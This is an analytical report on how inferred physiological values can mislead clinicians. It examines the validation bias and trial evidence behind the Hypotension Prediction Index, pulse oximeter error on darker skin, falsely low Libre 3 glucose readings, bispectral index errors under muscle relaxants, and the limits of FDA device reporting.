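Hatib and colleagues tested the index on records from 204 patients not used to train it, and reported an AUC of 0.95 five minutes before hypotension. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, thought the curve behind that number looked improbable. At one threshold the index had a sensitivity above 60% and a specificity of about 100%, which would mean that every warning above that threshold was followed by hypotension. That is hard to believe, because blood loss, surgical manipulation and anesthetic drugs can all lower a patient's pressure with little notice.

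They found a likely explanation in the published methods. Hatib and colleagues had picked their examples as follows:

- A positive example was the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode in which pressure stayed below 65 for at least a minute. The pressure at the time of the reading could be anything.
- A negative example was the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which every reading was above 75, at least 20 minutes away from any episode of hypotension.

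The second rule excludes a patient whose pressure rises from 70 to 80 over 15 minutes, which happens fairly often in an operating room. Every example with a pressure below 75 is therefore positive, and a program could classify all of these correctly from the current pressure alone.

These invented figures show the effect on a simple test that warns whenever the current pressure is below 75. Hypotension follows 100 of 1,000 moments at which a patient is not yet hypotensive.

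| Current mean pressure | Hypotension follows | No hypotension, all moments | No hypotension, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 mmHg | 70 | 270 | 0 |
| 75 mmHg or more | 30 | 630 | 630 |

Across all 1,000 moments, the test detects 70 of the 100 episodes and gives no warning at 630 of the other 900 moments, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 70%. Of its 340 warnings, 70 are correct, or 21%. The selection then removes the 270 false alarms. Sensitivity stays at 70%, but specificity and the share of warnings that are correct both rise to 100%. The AUC, which for a test with a single cut-off is the average of sensitivity and specificity, rises from 0.70 to 0.85, although the test has not changed. The real rule would also remove some of the 630, because it requires the pressure to stay above 75 for the whole half hour, but specificity would be 100% however many remained.

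Enevoldsen and Vistisen ran a fuller simulation of the same kind. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022) reports that the selection raised the AUC of current pressure from 0.75 to 0.93. It also cites real data from a French group that had forecast hypotension by extending a straight line through two successive pressure readings. When that group applied a similar restriction to its negative examples, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.88.

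The selection that biased the test also determined the model's training data, so rerunning the test on better data would not fix the model. Every training example with a pressure below 75 mmHg was labelled hypotension, so giving weight to any other feature could only make the model worse in that range. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that the index had become little more than the current pressure inverted, high when pressure was low. They could not prove this because the algorithm is secret and their simulation used only pressure.

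Enevoldsen and Vistisen counted eight later studies by other teams, which had not settled the matter. Three had used the same selection rule, and three more showed the same lopsided curve without explaining how they chose their negative examples. Only one of the eight had compared the index with the current blood pressure. The original paper had compared it with the change in pressure over a few minutes, which is a weak predictor because a fall from 100 to 90 is much less worrying than a fall from 80 to 70.

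The original accuracy figures also left out some episodes of hypotension. A 2022 review, *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, notes that Hatib and colleagues excluded those caused by clinical interventions, such as clamping a blood vessel or repositioning the patient. That is reasonable for testing whether a waveform carries early signs of trouble, but an anesthesiologist has to deal with those episodes too, and the reported sensitivity does not cover them.

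### Comparison with a blood pressure alarm

A monitor with an arterial catheter can already sound an alarm at any pressure the staff choose, at no extra cost, so the practical question is whether the index does better than an alarm set somewhat above 65 mmHg. In 2024, *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, by Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, compared the two in 100 patients having noncardiac surgery. An alarm at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's standard alarm 97% of the time. The AUC for predicting hypotension within five minutes was 0.89 for the index, 0.88 for the current pressure, and 0.66 for the change in pressure, which the index's developers had chosen as their comparison. Hypotension followed 31.9% of index alarms and 32.9% of pressure alarms set at 72 mmHg. Mulder and colleagues concluded that a pressure alarm could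 replace the algorithm.

The developers and several other researchers who had studied the index replied the same year with *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024), which pooled nine earlier studies with 2,022 patients and more than four million readings. Five of the fourteen authors worked for Edwards. They repeated the original analysis, then ran a "forward" one that took nearly every reading outside an episode of hypotension and looked at what happened next, as a clinician would. In patients with an arterial catheter, the index's AUC five minutes ahead fell from 0.957 in the original analysis to 0.923 in the forward one. They took this as support for the index, and it does show that a high score helps predict hypotension. But in the same forward analysis, the current blood pressure had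 an AUC of 0.932, slightly higher than the index's.

Davies and colleagues gave several reasons for not treating the index and blood pressure as equivalent. Neither mean, systolic nor diastolic pressure is a direct input to the index. At a pressure of 75, the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98, so the software does not always predict hypotension at that pressure. These facts rule out the strictest version of the criticism, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the index adds little. Combinations of waveform features can carry the pressure indirectly, and current pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The range from 7 to 98 gives only the extremes, not how often they occur, and a pressure of 75 lies right at the edge of the selection rule. In Mulder and colleagues' data, the pressure alarm that best matched the index was at 73, which is also suggestive because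 it is just below the cut-off in the training data.

They also pointed out that any quantity that changes gradually will seem to predict itself. Blood pressure changes gradually, so a reading of 67 often comes shortly before a reading of 64. Heart rate predicted its own fall below 60 beats a minute with an AUC of 0.973. They are right that this makes a high AUC unimpressive, but the same applies to the index's AUC, because the index largely follows the pressure. For an anesthesiologist choosing between an alarm based on the index and a cheaper one based on pressure, it hardly matters that the cheaper one works because pressure changes gradually.

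Their most practical point was that treating every pressure of 72 would usually mean giving drugs unnecessarily, because only 18% of readings of exactly 72 in patients with a catheter led to hypotension within 15 minutes. That is a good reason not to treat a pressure of 72 automatically, but about two thirds of index alarms in Mulder and colleagues' study were also false. The index did better on one other measure, Davies and colleagues' count of how many readings each method classified correctly. Its net advantage was 7.6% when both kinds of error were weighted equally, and 45% when moments with no subsequent hypotension were given ten times the weight.

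*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) partly explains where such an advantage might come from. The study used recordings from 91 surgical patients in Amsterdam whose anesthesiologists could not see the index, so its warnings could not have changed the treatment. It compared the score reaching 85, the pop-up that appears after 40 seconds at that level, and ordinary pressure alarms.

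| Type of alert | Correct alerts | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Index reaches 85 | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Index pop-up, after 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |

The pop-up was right nearly twice as often as a plain pressure alarm. However, most of the improvement came from the 40-second wait, which filters out brief dips, and adding the same wait to the pressure alarm improved it almost as much. Rellum and colleagues considered the two about equal once both had the delay, although they noted that current monitors do not offer a delayed pressure alarm and that nobody has tested one in a trial. They also found that the pop-up appeared on average 2.6 minutes before the episode, much less than the 5 to 15 minutes for which the developers had reported accuracy.

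On the first claim, the index forecasts fairly accurately, but so does the number next to it on the screen. A hospital would not learn this from an AUC of 0.95, even one calculated honestly. The same comparison would be useful for any inferred value. A cuffless blood pressure estimate, for instance, should have to be more accurate than the patient's last cuff reading.

### Whether the index reduces low pressure

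A forecast is useful only if staff act on it, and even a mediocre one can help if it gets them to act sooner. Trials of the index have mostly measured the time-weighted average of hypotension, which combines how far pressure falls below 65 mmHg with how long it stays there. A patient who spends 6 minutes of a two-hour operation at 55 mmHg has a deficit of 10 mmHg for 6 minutes, or 60 mmHg-minutes. Dividing that by 120 minutes gives an average of 0.5 mmHg.

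Two trials in 2020 had different results. In *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues randomized 68 patients at one center in the Netherlands, 34 to the index with a treatment protocol and 34 to standard care. The index group had significantly less hypotension and did not have more episodes of high blood pressure. Maheshwari and colleagues randomized 214 patients having moderate- or high-risk surgery, and Wijeysundera and colleagues report that this trial found no reduction in hypotension.

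One explanation for the difference is how often staff acted on the alarms. Rellum and colleagues write that the index has generally reduced hypotension in trials, provided that staff gave treatment after enough of its alarms, and they cite the trial by Maheshwari and colleagues in support of that requirement. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully defend the index. If anesthesiologists often decline to treat after a warning, a trial that includes those cases better predicts a hospital's results than one in which everyone complies. They may also have been right to decline, since many of the alarms are false.

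*The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues, 2021) also reported a positive result. Among 99 patients, the median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. But the index group also spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a vasopressor, relative to body weight. Both would be expected if some of the treatment went to patients whose pressure was not about to fall.

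*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found an average reduction of 0.21 mmHg (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.33) and about 10 minutes (4 to 16). Over a 220-minute operation, 0.21 mmHg amounts to 46 mmHg-minutes, roughly the same as ten fewer minutes at a pressure between 60 and 61 mmHg. So on average, the index and its treatment protocol together do seem to reduce low pressure modestly.

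The trials by Wijnberge and colleagues and by Tsoumpa and colleagues tested the index together with its treatment protocol, because the index group had both a new number and instructions for acting on it, while the control group had usual care. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that the benefit could come from closer attention to blood pressure, which an alarm at 75 might also bring about. That isn't certain, because Wijeysundera and colleagues describe a randomized trial of 1,598 patients in which extra alarms and pager messages for systolic pressure below 80 did not reduce hypotension. Those alarms came only once pressure was already low, so an earlier one might have done better. A trial comparing the index with a pressure alarm, using the same treatment protocol in both groups, would settle this, but there isn't one.

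### Whether patients do better

Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with kidney injury, heart attack and death. This does not show that raising the pressure prevents them, because sicker patients are more likely to have both low pressure and these outcomes. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite some evidence that it can help, a French trial in which tailoring blood pressure targets to the patient reduced organ dysfunction after major surgery. But that trial tested a different strategy, and ten fewer minutes of low pressure near the threshold may do little to protect the kidneys.

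Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues tested the index directly on this question. Between October 2022 and February 2024, they randomized 958 patients having major abdominal surgery at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analyzed 917. In the index group, a score above 80 triggered a protocol of fluids and drugs. In the other group, anesthesiologists gave their usual care, which included another advanced monitor for nearly half the patients. The anesthesiologists knew which group a patient was in, but the staff who assessed complications did not. Edwards had no part in the trial, although several authors had received fees from the company for other work.

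Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 28 of 459 patients in the index group (6.1%) and 32 of 458 in the standard group (7.0%), a risk ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Overall complications were slightly more common in the index group (31.9% against 29.7%), and five of its patients died within 30 days, compared with four in the standard group. Chance easily explains both differences. The clearest difference was in treatment, as 89.1% of the index group received drugs to support their circulation, compared with 76.9% of the standard group, or about one additional patient in eight.

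The trial does not prove that the index has no effect on kidneys. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the risk, from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic for a monitor. The confidence interval includes both a reduction of almost half and an increase of half. If the true effect were the observed reduction from 7.0% to 6.1%, a trial would need about 12,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

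A more serious limitation is that the trial did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely staff followed the protocol. The trial may have found no benefit because the index failed to reduce hypotension at these hospitals, because hypotension fell but this did not help the kidneys, or because the additional drugs did some harm that cancelled the gain. Lack of training is an unlikely explanation, since all the hospitals already had experience with the index, but the data are not enough to tell the other three apart. Recording adherence, blood pressure and kidney outcomes in the same patients would have cost more and been difficult in the control group, where the monitors varied.

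Reviews cannot show whether using the index prevents harm to patients if they collect only evidence on predictive accuracy and hypotension. The systematic review *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* gathered AUCs and several measures of hypotension from studies of the index, but its list of data to extract did not include kidney injury, complications or deaths.

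### What a hospital could have known at each date

In 2018, a hospital considering the index could read in a leading anesthesiology journal that it had an AUC of 0.95. The same paper described the selection rule in its methods section and included a diagram in the supplement, so any reader could in principle have spotted the problem, but it took four years. Vistisen, who helped to expose it, had earlier coauthored one of the validation studies. It would be unreasonable to blame a purchasing committee for missing it. Edwards was better placed to find the problem because it had the recordings. It could have compared the index with current blood pressure before selling it, which is all that Davies and colleagues eventually did with data from existing studies.

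The first warning came in 2019, when Ranucci and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.768 after choosing their negative examples in a way that, as Enevoldsen and Vistisen explain, avoided the bias. The result was easy to dismiss because the study had just 77 episodes of hypotension, mostly from a different kind of surgery. A hospital manager was more likely to see OR Manager's *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension* (2020), a short trade-press item on the positive Dutch trial. It did call the study preliminary and gave the number of patients. By the end of 2020 the larger trial, which found no benefit, was also public, and a careful hospital would have concluded that the effect on blood pressure was uncertain and the effect on complications unknown.

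After September 2022, a hospital had good reason to doubt the accuracy figures. Even so, Wijeysundera and colleagues advised that anesthesiologists could reasonably keep using the index, provided they remembered that it might give more false alarms than the early studies implied. That seems fair given the evidence at the time, since the criticism still rested on a simulation. In February 2024, Vistisen and Enevoldsen were more critical in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*. They called for new validation or a complete redevelopment, and pointed to an erratum that had withdrawn the main conclusion of one published validation study.

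By April 2024, both an independent group and the developers' own team had published figures in which current blood pressure predicted hypotension about as well as the index. After that, a hospital could no longer justify buying the index by claiming that it predicted hypotension that the blood pressure reading did not. The hospital could still cite the trials in which patients had less hypotension. But once the kidney-injury trial appeared in January 2025, a hospital that told patients or its board that the index prevents complications would have been making a claim that the largest trial had tested and did not support.

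A hospital that already owns the monitor can test the index without waiting for the next publication. It can record the index and blood pressure side by side in its own patients, as Mulder and colleagues did with 100 of theirs, and check whether the index alarm gives its anesthesiologists any warning that a cheaper blood pressure alarm would not.

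## Cases in which inferred values misled their users

Anesthesiologists who use the Hypotension Prediction Index can see the patient's actual blood pressure next to the forecast. People who rely on a fingertip oximeter, a glucose sensor or a brain monitor usually have no true value to compare with the reading, and each of these devices has shown wrong numbers that looked normal.

### How an oximeter turns light into a saturation

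A pulse oximeter shines red light (about 660 nanometers) and infrared light (about 940) into the skin, usually at a fingertip. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light than hemoglobin carrying oxygen, and less infrared. The light also passes through skin, bone and veins, so the device relies on the small part of the signal that rises and falls with each heartbeat, which comes mainly from the arteries. For each color it divides this pulsing part (AC) by the steady part (DC), then takes the ratio of the two results:

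R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

Light scatters in tissue in complicated ways, so theory alone does not convert R into a saturation accurately enough. Manufacturers use a curve fitted on volunteers instead. Healthy adults breathe air with less and less oxygen until their arterial saturation falls to about 70%, while staff draw arterial blood and record R. A common textbook approximation of the resulting curve is

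saturation = 110 − 25R

An R of 0.5 gives a saturation of 97.5%, and an R of 0.8 gives 90%. In effect, the oximeter assigns each patient the average saturation of volunteers who had the same R. If the patient's skin affects the light differently than the volunteers' skin did, the reading will be wrong.

Skin pigment can distort a pulse oximeter's reading. In the simplest theory it has no effect, because melanin that lets through 60% of the red light reduces the pulsing and steady parts of the signal equally and so cancels out of R. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) explains why it may not cancel in practice. A light-emitting diode produces a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. The study tested the effect on Hampshire pigs,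 which have both dark and light patches of skin, so the same blood could be measured through each. Under dark skin, the red signal responded less to falling saturation. R then rises less than it should, and the oximeter reads too high. On the textbook line, an R of 0.74 instead of 0.80 turns a true 90% into 91.5%.

### Hidden low oxygen

In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter read 92–96%, a range that would reassure many doctors.

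| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 samples (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 samples (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 samples (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 samples (6.2%) |

Adjusting for age, sex and the severity of circulatory failure hardly changed the Michigan figures. A later analysis, described in NEJM Journal Watch, covered more than 128,000 paired readings from over 26,000 adults. It also found hidden low oxygen more often in Black patients after adjustment.

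The data came from hospital records rather than planned experiments. Recorded race is a crude proxy for skin tone, and saturation can change in ten minutes. The samples also came only from patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial test, so 11.7% is not the rate among all Black patients with such a reading. But these weaknesses alone seem unlikely to explain a threefold difference at two separate sets of hospitals.

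Doctors seem to have acted on the false readings. MDedge reports that a study by Gottlieb and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* linked falsely high readings to less supplemental oxygen for people of color. US treatment guidelines during the COVID-19 pandemic relied on blood oxygen levels. UCSF's *Pulse oximeters don't work as well on darker skin* cites an estimate that oximeter error could have delayed Black patients' treatment by 4.5 hours. Patients with hidden low oxygen also later had more organ failure and deaths in the hospital than patients without it, although the two groups had looked similar at first.

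Doctors use oximeter readings to treat so many patients that the error very probably harmed some of them, but these studies do not show which ones. A patient whose low oxygen the oximeter missed may have died because treatment came late, or because the low oxygen was a sign of more severe disease that would have been fatal anyway.

Oximeter errors can also affect diagnosis, not just treatment. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to grade sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), scoring by oxygen level identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white participants, with airflow as the reference. Some Black patients may therefore get a milder diagnosis than they should.

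### Newer studies that qualify the finding

Later researchers have measured skin color directly, with less simple results. The American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) describes a study of 631 intensive care patients at a San Francisco hospital. The oximeters read too low on average, and this average error was smaller in patients with darker skin. Periop Leader (2025) reports that these patients still had a higher risk of a reading that was too high. Both findings can be true because individual readings vary widely, so when the average is less far below the true value, more readings are too high. Only 14% of the participants had dark skin, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, so the estimates for them are less certain.

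The best evidence on missed cases comes from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), which tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service (NHS) in England had supplied to COVID-19 patients for use at home. Staff in 24 intensive care units recorded readings from 903 patients and drew arterial blood immediately afterward, which gave 11,018 pairs of measurements. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. All five models read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high, which resembles shrinkage toward the average. Darker skin therefore made the error worse for patients with low saturation, though it could make readings more accurate for those with high saturation.

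A difference of one point can matter because NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues calculated how often a patient whose true saturation was 92% or less would get a reading above 94%. Depending on the oximeter model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The best model on dark skin missed a smaller share of cases than the worst model on light skin. A health service that had these figures when buying oximeters could therefore have prevented many of the misses by choosing a different model.

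A simple calculation shows how a small shift in average error can have a large effect. Suppose the true saturation is 91% and readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the oximeter reads 0.5 points too high on average, about 11% of readings exceed 94%. If darker skin adds another 1.2 points, the share rises to 26%. Yet the usual measure of accuracy, the root-mean-square error, rises only from 2.1 to 2.6 points because random variation accounts for most of it, so it stays below the FDA's recommended limit of 3 points.

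The errors in this study may be larger than those among people at home, because many intensive care patients have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the effect of skin tone. The five models were also cheap, and hospital oximeters may be more accurate. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier prospective studies of about 400 patients each, with conflicting results on whether skin tone affected accuracy, though in both studies researchers judged skin tone by eye. Overall, the evidence supports a real bias that varies a good deal between models and matters most when saturation is low.

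### Slow changes to the testing rules

Clinicians can reduce the danger by watching trends and drawing arterial blood when a patient looks sicker than the reading indicates. They can't correct the reading by, say, subtracting two points for dark skin, because the error varies with the device model and the true saturation. Manufacturers, however, can measure the bias of each model, and regulators can require them to.

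FDA and manufacturers were slow to address pulse oximeters' poor performance on darker skin. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* notes that the first reports of the problem are almost 40 years old. In 2013 FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin color, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A manufacturer may have tested diverse volunteers without mentioning it in the summary, but then hospitals could not learn the result from the summary.

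FDA warned the public about the problem in February 2021 and held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends much larger tests than the current international standard. That standard requires only 10 participants and does not address skin tone. Under the draft, a manufacturer would test at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. The calibration curve should not have been fitted with data from any of these participants. Many studies of blood pressure networks did not separate training and test subjects in this way.

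Under the draft, the largest difference in average error between skin-tone groups should also be under 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85% and under 1.5 points above 85%. Martin and colleagues consider the second limit too loose, since the models they tested differed by no more than about 1.5 points between light and dark skin and still had very different rates of missed cases. The oximeter in the calculation above, with a difference of 1.2 points, could pass if the study were large enough to show that the difference was below 1.5. A direct limit on missed cases near the treatment threshold would address the danger better, but testing it would take more readings.

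The draft is still not in effect. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the oximeter guidance on a list of documents "under construction", below its two lists of priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing the guidance is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would only make recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that the draft asks manufacturers to test oximeters already on the market and send FDA the data, and that FDA plans to publish a list of models labeled as performing equally across skin tones.

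Manufacturers have begun to compete on how well their pulse oximeters work across skin tones. Medtronic has clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports that the new Philips sensor has a root-mean-square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. An error that small leaves less room for bias, but a hospital should still ask how often the sensor misses low saturation in patients with dark skin.

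### Glucose sensors that read falsely low

The oximeters worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for some patients. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus continuous glucose sensors had a production fault instead. In November 2025, after internal testing, the company warned that some sensors were giving falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines and said it had fixed the cause. The line had produced about 3 million sensors for the US, roughly half of which had already expired or been used. The false readings were dangerous even though nothing in the announcement suggests a fault in the software.

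Suppose a man with diabetes has a glucose of 250 mg/dL and takes one unit of insulin for every 50 mg/dL above a target of 100. He needs three units, but if his sensor reads 100, he takes none. If it reads 60, he eats sugar to treat a low glucose he does not have, and his glucose rises further. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns of both mistakes, skipped or delayed insulin and excessive carbohydrate, though it doesn't describe what particular patients did. Some users also connect the sensor to a pump that doses insulin automatically, so a wrong reading can cause a wrong dose without any decision by the user.

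In its first announcement, Abbott reported 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none in the US. By January 7, 2026, it had reported 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths. FDA placed the recall in its most serious class in February. The added reports may describe new injuries, but publicity also leads people to report older ones.

Abbott called the events "potentially associated" with the fault, and FDA calls them "associated" with it. Neither phrase means that someone investigated each case and found the sensor caused the harm. People with diabetes can have dangerously high glucose for other reasons, such as infection or a blocked insulin pump. To establish the cause of a death, an investigator would need the sensor's serial number, its stored readings, a blood test from about the same time and a record of insulin doses. The fault and the direction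 of the error are well established, but the number of deaths the fault caused is not.

FDA's label makes it hard to blame the users. The IDO2 index is adjunctive, but the Libre 3 is meant to replace blood glucose tests for most treatment decisions, so a patient who skipped insulin because of a low reading was using the device as intended. Abbott and FDA did advise patients to use a finger-prick meter when readings do not match symptoms or expectations. This advice is sensible, but moderately high glucose may cause no noticeable symptoms, and many patients expect a reading in the normal range. Patients see only one sensor at a time and could do little until Abbott warned them. Abbott was responsible for finding the fault and withdrawing the sensors because it could test samples from a whole production line.

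### A brain monitor that needed muscle activity

The bispectral index is a number from 0 to 100 that anesthesiologists use to judge whether a patient is unconscious. A monitor computes it from electrical signals on the forehead, mainly the brain activity recorded in the electroencephalogram (EEG). Awake people normally score above 90, and the usual target during surgery is 40 to 60. The index's developers fitted features of the EEG to recordings from people under varying levels of sedation. One feature compares the signal's power at 30–47 cycles a second with its power at 11–20. Forehead muscles also produce signals in the higher band, so muscle tension can look like wakefulness.

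Schuller and colleagues (2015), in *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, tested what happens to the index when that muscle activity disappears. They gave ten awake volunteers muscle relaxants, which paralyze the body without causing unconsciousness. A tight cuff kept the drug out of one forearm so that the volunteers could still signal with that hand. The index fell to as low as 44, and in some volunteers it stayed below 60 for several minutes, which are readings expected of a patient ready for surgery. It did not return to its starting level until the volunteers could move again.

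Such an error matters most for patients who cannot show that they are awake. NAP5, a large British and Irish audit, estimated in 2014 that there was one report of accidental awareness for roughly every 8,000 general anesthetics with a muscle relaxant, against one for every 136,000 without. A patient who wakes and is not paralyzed can usually move, and the anesthesiologist will notice. The anesthesiologist needs the index more when the patient is paralyzed, but it is also more likely to be wrong then.

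The experiment does not show how often this misleads anyone in an operating room, where patients also receive an anesthetic that slows the EEG. Two large trials give some idea of the overall effect of using the index. In the B-Aware trial (2004), 2 of 1,225 patients monitored with the index reported awareness, compared with 11 of 1,238 who had routine care. In the BAG-RECALL trial (2011), there were 7 cases among 2,861 patients monitored with the index and 2 among 2,852 monitored with an alarm based on the concentration of anesthetic gas in their breath. The index seems better than no special monitoring but not better than a simpler alarm, much as with the Hypotension Prediction Index. Neither trial shows whether a muscle relaxant had lowered the index in any case of awareness, so there is no confirmed count of injuries from this error.

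A smaller experiment on three awake volunteers had shown the same effect in 2003, with an earlier version of the monitor. The manufacturer, the only party able to change the algorithm, could have investigated the effect thoroughly in the following years. Anesthesiologists can also protect their patients by checking the gas concentration, or the raw EEG if they know how to read it, before reducing the anesthetic because of a low index.

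### What adverse event reports show

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Clinicians and patients may report any problem. A report requires only a suspicion that the device contributed to harm, so it does not prove that the device caused it.

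*More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% described actual harm and 66% a hazard that could have led to harm. In 82% of the reports, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Mistakes in using the device accounted for only 7% of the reports, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. The reports probably understate how often the algorithms themselves go wrong, because operators are less likely to notice and report a plausible wrong number than a failed scan.

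Many reports also contain too little detail. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices with machine learning. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the machine-learning component and that another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The reporter usually has no access to the algorithm and may not know that the device uses one.

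Above all, someone has to discover that the estimate was wrong, which usually takes a reference measurement. Putcha and colleagues cite a 2018 study of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in which only 1.1% had an arterial blood gas test. If 500 such patients had seriously wrong oximeter readings and doctors tested 1.1% of them, they would discover five or six of the errors, and probably fewer if the readings were falsely reassuring. A doctor who does find a low saturation will treat the patient, but may never think of the discrepancy as a device problem to report.

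There are more reports about the Libre 3 partly because its readings are easy to check against a reference measurement. Many people with diabetes have a finger-prick meter at home, and Abbott could test sensors from the suspect production line. The evidence on oximeters came mostly from researchers who compared thousands of stored readings with blood samples, not from people reporting individual errors. Neither kind of check is possible for an inferred venous saturation or an imputed lactate unless a hospital takes enough reference samples and stores the software's output with them. Software that US law does not count as a medical device is also exempt from mandatory device reporting.

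No published case seems to trace a patient's injury conclusively to a physiological value that a machine-learning model inferred wrongly. That would require showing what the software displayed, what the true value was, that the error changed what someone did, and that the patient would otherwise have done better. A broad definition of learned models would also include oximeter curves and the bispectral index, which developers fit to data. But even for those older devices, the evidence consists of demonstrated errors and statistical associations with harm, not confirmed individual injuries. Few people are in a position to confirm such an injury, so the absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence of safety.

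### Race in vital signs

A biased reading may also affect software that uses it. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tested whether an algorithm could tell a patient's recorded race from vital signs alone. They used records from US intensive care units and matched 844 Black patients to 844 White patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The inputs were heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure (from cuffs and catheters) and oxygen saturation (from oximeters and blood samples).

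Their main model reached an AUC of 0.74. They then gave it different sets of inputs to find where the information came from.

| Inputs to the model | AUC, Black and White patients |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
| Oximeter saturation, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.72 |
| Blood-sample saturation, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.60 |
| Cuff blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.64 |
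| Catheter blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.63 |
| Only how often staff took measurements | 0.57 |

Replacing the oximeter readings with blood samples removed much of the model's ability, which fits the bias in oximeters. The typical oximeter reading was 99% in Black patients and 98% in White patients, while the blood samples were almost equal at 97.6% and 97.4%. But a model that used only invasive measurements still reached 0.64, and Velichkovska and colleagues could not explain why. One possible explanation is that the model was partly identifying the hospital. They did not match patients by hospital, and some hospitals may both treat more Black patients and manage blood pressure differently.

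The exact numbers are also somewhat unstable. A simpler method, logistic regression, scored 0.61 with all the vital signs but 0.73 with only the oximeter, heart rate and breathing rate. Extra information should not make a well-fitted model so much worse, so the model may have overfitted a fairly small group of patients. The oximeter result is more convincing because every method tried produced it.

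The study shows that leaving race out of a model's inputs is not enough to make the model independent of race. It doesn't show that any clinical model uses race in this way, or that doing so would harm Black patients. Velichkovska and colleagues trained their model to recover race, and did not test one that recommends treatment. An AUC of 0.74 is too low to identify an individual's race reliably. Differences in vital signs between groups can also come from the devices, the care or the patients' circumstances rather than from biology.

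Whether the hidden information does harm depends on what a model learns to predict. Suppose two patients both have an oximeter reading of 94%, but one has a true saturation of 93% and the other 91%. A model trained on true saturations from blood samples could use traces of race in the other vital signs to correct part of the error. A model trained to imitate doctors' decisions could use the same traces to give the second patient less oxygen, because doctors who trusted the oximeter gave similar patients less. Developers therefore need to check errors separately for each racial group, which, as Velichkovska and colleagues suggest, means collecting data on race instead of deleting it.

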